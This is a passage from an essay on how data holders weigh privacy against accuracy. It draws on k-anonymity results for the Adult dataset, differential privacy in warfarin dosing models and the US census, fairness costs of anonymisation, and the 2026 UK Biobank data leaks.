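Brickell and Shmatikov's attack figures look less alarming if we ask whether each inference depended on the target's own record, as with Anna the smoker. Their data cover 45,222 people and 740 possible combinations of age, sex and race, or about 61 people per combination. Even the exact table therefore revealed mostly which occupations are common in each group. At k = 1,000, the attacker's guess was based on at least a thousand people, and leaving out the target would almost never have changed it. k-anonymity barely reduced the attacker's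 gain largely because there was little individual information to protect. The experiment is weak evidence about tables with many quasi-identifiers, where most rows are unique.

Before trying anything more elaborate, a data holder can delete the quasi-identifiers and retrain the model to see how much accuracy is lost. On the Adult dataset, deleting age, sex and race reduced accuracy in predicting income from 82.8% to 82.4%, so keeping a coarsened version of those columns would have helped very little if the only goal was to predict income. But the same deletion reduced accuracy in predicting marital status from 69.4% to 58.6%.

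## When a loss of accuracy is acceptable

Deleting age, sex and race from the Adult dataset cost very little accuracy in one prediction task and a great deal in another. Whether a data holder should accept such a loss depends on what it gains in return and on who bears the cost. Holders who want to publish usually argue roughly as follows:

1. The release will do public good, because researchers will learn useful things from it.
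2. The risk to each person in the data is small.
3. Anonymisation makes the data only slightly less accurate.
4. The holder should therefore publish.

Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow when another way of sharing the data would do as much good with less risk. The claims are also often weaker than they look.

### What a release adds

Research data can do a great deal of good. UK Biobank, for example, has collected DNA, medical records and details of daily life from about 500,000 people in Britain, and researchers have used these records in over 18,000 papers, according to *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, a 2026 editorial by Rocher and Morley in the medical journal BMJ. But UK Biobank never published those records. Researchers had to apply for access, and their institutions signed a contract.

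Releasing a public file is therefore justified only by the benefits it adds to those of a more restricted arrangement. These can be substantial. Students, journalists and small companies can use a public file without anyone's permission, and anybody can check the results. Adult became a standard test dataset partly because it was so easy to download.

A holder can also make data less accurate without protecting anyone. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, and the European Commission has proposed a method for anonymising it. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) argues that this method makes the data less useful and provides no meaningful privacy. It describes two better procedures. The holder can choose a guarantee, such as k-anonymity, and look for the version of the data that satisfies it while losing the least usefulness.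 Or the holder can start from what analysts need and adjust the protection until the measured risk is acceptable. Either way, the holder knows what protection the data gained in exchange for the lost accuracy.

### Warfarin doses

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent strokes, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves them at risk of clots, and too much can cause severe bleeding. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied models trained on data from 2,644 patients. The models predict a patient's dose from age, height, other medicines and variants of two genes.

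They first showed that publishing such a model can reveal genetic information. An attacker who knows a patient's dose and background tries each possible gene variant in the model and picks the one that best explains the dose. For one of the genes, this gave the right variant up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing. The attack was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so most of the gain came from the general relationship between the gene and the dose, as in the example of the insurer and Anna the smoker.

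Fredrikson and colleagues then added noise to achieve differential privacy. At ε = 1 or less, attackers could no longer predict the variants accurately. Because the attack relied mostly on a general relationship, the noise must have obscured that relationship, which a doctor also needs from the model.

To find out how this would affect patients, the researchers simulated a clinical trial. Each simulated patient started on the standard 10 mg a day, a dose from the ordinary model, or a dose from a private model. Over 90 simulated days, clinics measured how quickly the patient's blood clotted and adjusted the dose. The researchers then used the clotting measurements to calculate the risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

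At ε = 5 or less, patients who started on a private model's dose had up to 1.26 times the risk of those on the standard dose. The private models reduced risks only at ε = 20 or more, which gives almost no privacy guarantee. At strong privacy settings, patients would have been better off with the standard dose, which uses nobody's data.

This was a simulation, with a small training set and the noise methods of 2014. Methods have improved since, and Chen and colleagues' best program lost little accuracy at ε = 1. But they tested predictions about matters such as income and loans, and they did not measure how the errors would affect people. A lender may not notice such a loss. For a dosing program, the accuracy score alone isn't enough to judge whether the loss is harmless, because that depends on which patients get the wrong dose and whether it is too high or too low.

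### Who bears the loss

A small average loss of accuracy can also be a large loss for some people. Arcolezi and colleagues trained models on k-anonymous versions of three datasets: Adult, Compas (risk scores for criminal defendants), and a file of American incomes more recent than Adult. They raised k as high as 100 and compared results by sex and by race.

On Adult, the gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women whom the model recognised grew from 0.2 on the original data to nearly 0.8 at k = 100. With a gap of 0.8, a model that found 90% of high-earning men would find only 10% of high-earning women. The gap between the shares of all men and all women whom the model predicted to be high earners also grew, from 0.38 to almost 0.68. On all three datasets, at least two of the three measures of fairness between groups got worse, though only slightly for race on Adult.

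According to the paper's abstract, anonymisation worsened such measures by "up to four orders of magnitude", or ten thousand times, but the largest increase in its main results is about fourfold. These gaps can't exceed 1, so one can grow ten-thousandfold only if it was almost zero to begin with, and the ratio is then a poor measure of harm.

Scores for individual fairness, which measure whether a model treats similar people similarly, mostly improved, and one was nearly perfect from k = 10 upwards. They improved because coarsening makes people's records more alike, so the model has fewer differences to respond to. Arcolezi and colleagues warn that better scores may not mean people are treated more fairly. A data holder could easily quote the improved score and leave out the gap between men and women.

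When the researchers used larger datasets, accuracy improved but the gaps between groups stayed about the same. Their settings were harsh, since they treated every column except the one being predicted as a quasi-identifier and let the software delete up to 20% of the rows. They recommend moderate protection, such as k = 10.

Differential privacy does not reliably avoid the problem either. Arcolezi and colleagues cite some studies in which adding noise during training widened the gaps between groups, and others in which it had a limited effect. In a few studies that added noise to each person's data before collecting it, the gaps narrowed.

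### A small risk to many people

If each of 500,000 people in a file has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being re-identified, 50 people would still be exposed on average. They would probably be those with the most unusual records.

The risk can also increase after publication, as it did for the masked AgentDoxx interviews once newer models could attack them. By then, the holder can't withdraw a public file. A diagnosis may matter for the rest of a person's life, and genetic data may also concern their children. The holder therefore needs to consider how large the risk could become while the information still matters. Differential privacy has an advantage here, because better attacks can't exceed the limit that ε sets.

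Privacy failures can also make future data less accurate. Rocher and Morley describe how 1.5 million people in England opted out of sharing their data before Care.data, a planned national database of family doctors' records, collapsed in 2016. Opt-outs almost doubled in one month in 2021 after a similar plan. Members of minority ethnic groups are among the least willing to share data, and Rocher and Morley argue that they are also the most likely to be harmed by poorly targeted AI models. If they opt out, models trained on the remaining records will represent them less accurately.

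### The American census

The US Census Bureau was unusually open about how it traded accuracy for privacy in its national count. Before the 2020 census, it applied its new differentially private method to the 2010 answers and published the results so that data users could see the errors for their own towns. The last test before the final decision used ε = 12.2. Users objected that the figures were still too inaccurate for small places and tribal areas, and the Bureau raised ε to 19.61 for the tables used to draw voting districts.

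Some critics thought the noise was unnecessary. The Bureau had justified the noise with a simulated attack that reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 tables and matched them to named people. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that the Bureau had not compared the attack's success with chance, and their own simulation suggested that chance would explain most of the matches.

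In 2023 John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, and colleagues answered with a narrower result. They looked at people who differed from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity, in areas where the reconstruction was perfect. For 3.4 million such people, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, far better than statistical guessing. Both sides had a point, because much of the attack's average success was unremarkable but it seriously exposed people with unusual records.

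Abowd had also argued, with the economist Ian Schmutte in 2019, that choosing ε is a social choice. Everyone shares the benefits of accurate statistics and of confidentiality, and more of one means less of the other. An agency should therefore add protection until the harm to the public from losing a little more accuracy equals the benefit of the extra privacy. They acknowledged that researchers knew too little about how much people value either, so the Bureau could not use this rule to calculate ε.

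The US government changed its policy on protecting statistical data in June 2026 with the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that covers the Census Bureau. The order makes accurate information "a primary objective" and bans adding noise to any statistical product, including by the older techniques of swapping values between records and publishing synthetic data. The Bureau must coarsen its figures instead, and may withhold them only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately, without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

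If a village has two residents over 90, the Census Bureau might publish "3" after adding noise. Under the order, it could publish "0 to 9", combine the village with its neighbours, or publish nothing. A slightly wrong figure may be more useful to a village clerk than none. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges that coarsening and withholding can reduce the data available on small areas and groups. North Carolina OSBM (2026), the state's budget office, points out that the Bureau developed its noise methods to publish more about such places.

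The order could also weaken confidentiality. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that it brings protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau had called insufficient based on its simulated attacks. Those attacks combined many exact tables about the same people, and coarse tables are still exact. The Bureau can reduce the risk by publishing fewer or coarser tables, but the more it does so, the less accurate its statistics for small places will be.

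Elected governments are entitled to decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do for roads and medicines. But the order specifies a method and no level of risk, whereas the 2020 policy specified a level that anybody could criticise. As of August 2026, the Bureau planned to publish test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and invite comments, which would let the public judge at least the accuracy of the data.

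The dispute also shows that the ε chosen for one release cannot limit what a later release reveals. The Bureau still has the exact 2020 answers, and Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has proposed publishing the 2020 results again without differential privacy.

### UK Biobank's controlled access

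Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that restricting access may be the best answer where privacy and accuracy fundamentally conflict. But restricting access can also go wrong, as UK Biobank shows.

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download records without names and other identifiers, on condition that they deleted the records afterwards. In 2024 it began to require nearly all researchers to work on its own online platform. But they could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records.

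In April 2026 an anonymous researcher reported that someone was offering UK Biobank data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. UK Biobank (2026), in a report by its oversight committee, traced three listings to research projects it had approved at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. One listing offered records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnoses. The marketplace's owner, Alibaba, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and could verify little independently.

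A month earlier, the Guardian had reported that researchers repeatedly posted UK Biobank data by accident on GitHub, a code-sharing site. UK Biobank sent at least 80 legal notices to have files removed. One file contained hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's cooperation, the newspaper used two facts to find that person's record. UK Biobank replied that it knows of no participant being identified without their cooperation. That is some reassurance, but anyone who identified participants for their own purposes would have little reason to report it.

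When UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, researchers lost analyses that were still running and warned that they would miss thesis deadlines. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced a plan to reopen it in stages from September, at first without letting anyone download results. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and software would take over the checks by early 2027. *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a University of Manchester notice to its researchers, describes the staged reopening as under way.

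Controlled access failed here, but UK Biobank could still trace the leak, ban the institutions and close the platform, which would have been impossible with a public file. The data that researchers downloaded before the platform became compulsory is a harder problem for the committee, because UK Biobank has to rely on them to delete it. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that oversight has to continue after researchers are approved, for as long as they have the data.

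### Sharing answers or a single model

Researchers can also send their analysis to the data. The hospital gives them an artificial table with the same columns as the real records, and they use it to write and test a program. The hospital then runs the program on the real records and returns the result. Several hospitals can train one model together through federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and shares only the changes to the model's parameters.

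This prevents anyone from copying the table, but every result that leaves the hospital still releases information about patients. Exact averages can reveal one person's value, as in the example of Rick's salary. A check that looks for rows of patient data would also miss records that a model had memorised in its parameters. The hospital still needs to add noise, test the results with attacks or limit who receives them.

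If the hospital knows exactly which prediction people need, it can train one model with differential privacy and publish only that model. This can reduce accuracy less than adding noise to the data. But a model that predicts diabetes is of little use to someone who studies asthma, and the warfarin trial shows that even a model for a single purpose may be too inaccurate to use.

| Way of sharing | What outsiders receive | Can the holder stop it later? | Main cost |
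|---|---|---|---|
| Public anonymised file | Every row, in altered form | No | Lost detail, and risk that grows as attacks improve |
| Supervised access | Results, if somebody checks what leaves | Yes, except for copies already taken | Staff, delays and excluded researchers |
| Sending the analysis to the data | Answers to approved programs | Yes, except for results already returned | Slower work, and leaks through exact results |
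| One differentially private model | A model for one task | No, but its ε does not weaken | Lost accuracy, and no use for other questions |

For detailed health records, the best starting point is usually supervised access with checks on what users take out. A private model can be added if the task is clear and there are enough patients. A public file makes more sense for short, coarse tables, or for statistics that everyone needs to be able to check, such as the census.

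### Questions for the data holder

Before deciding, a data holder should be able to answer these questions in writing:

- Who will use the data, and for which decisions? If a model will guide treatment, what happens to patients when it makes the errors that the protection is likely to cause, and would they do better with no model?
- Would deleting a few columns, answering queries or supervising access serve those users nearly as well?
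- What has the lost accuracy paid for? The answer should be a guarantee, with its assumptions, or the results of attacks on the most unusual records.
- How much accuracy does each group lose, including people whose rows the software deletes?
- If attacks became far better in ten years, which facts in the release could still hurt someone?
- Who else will have the original records by then, and could they publish them?
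- Did the people in the data, or anyone who represents them, have a say in how much risk to accept?
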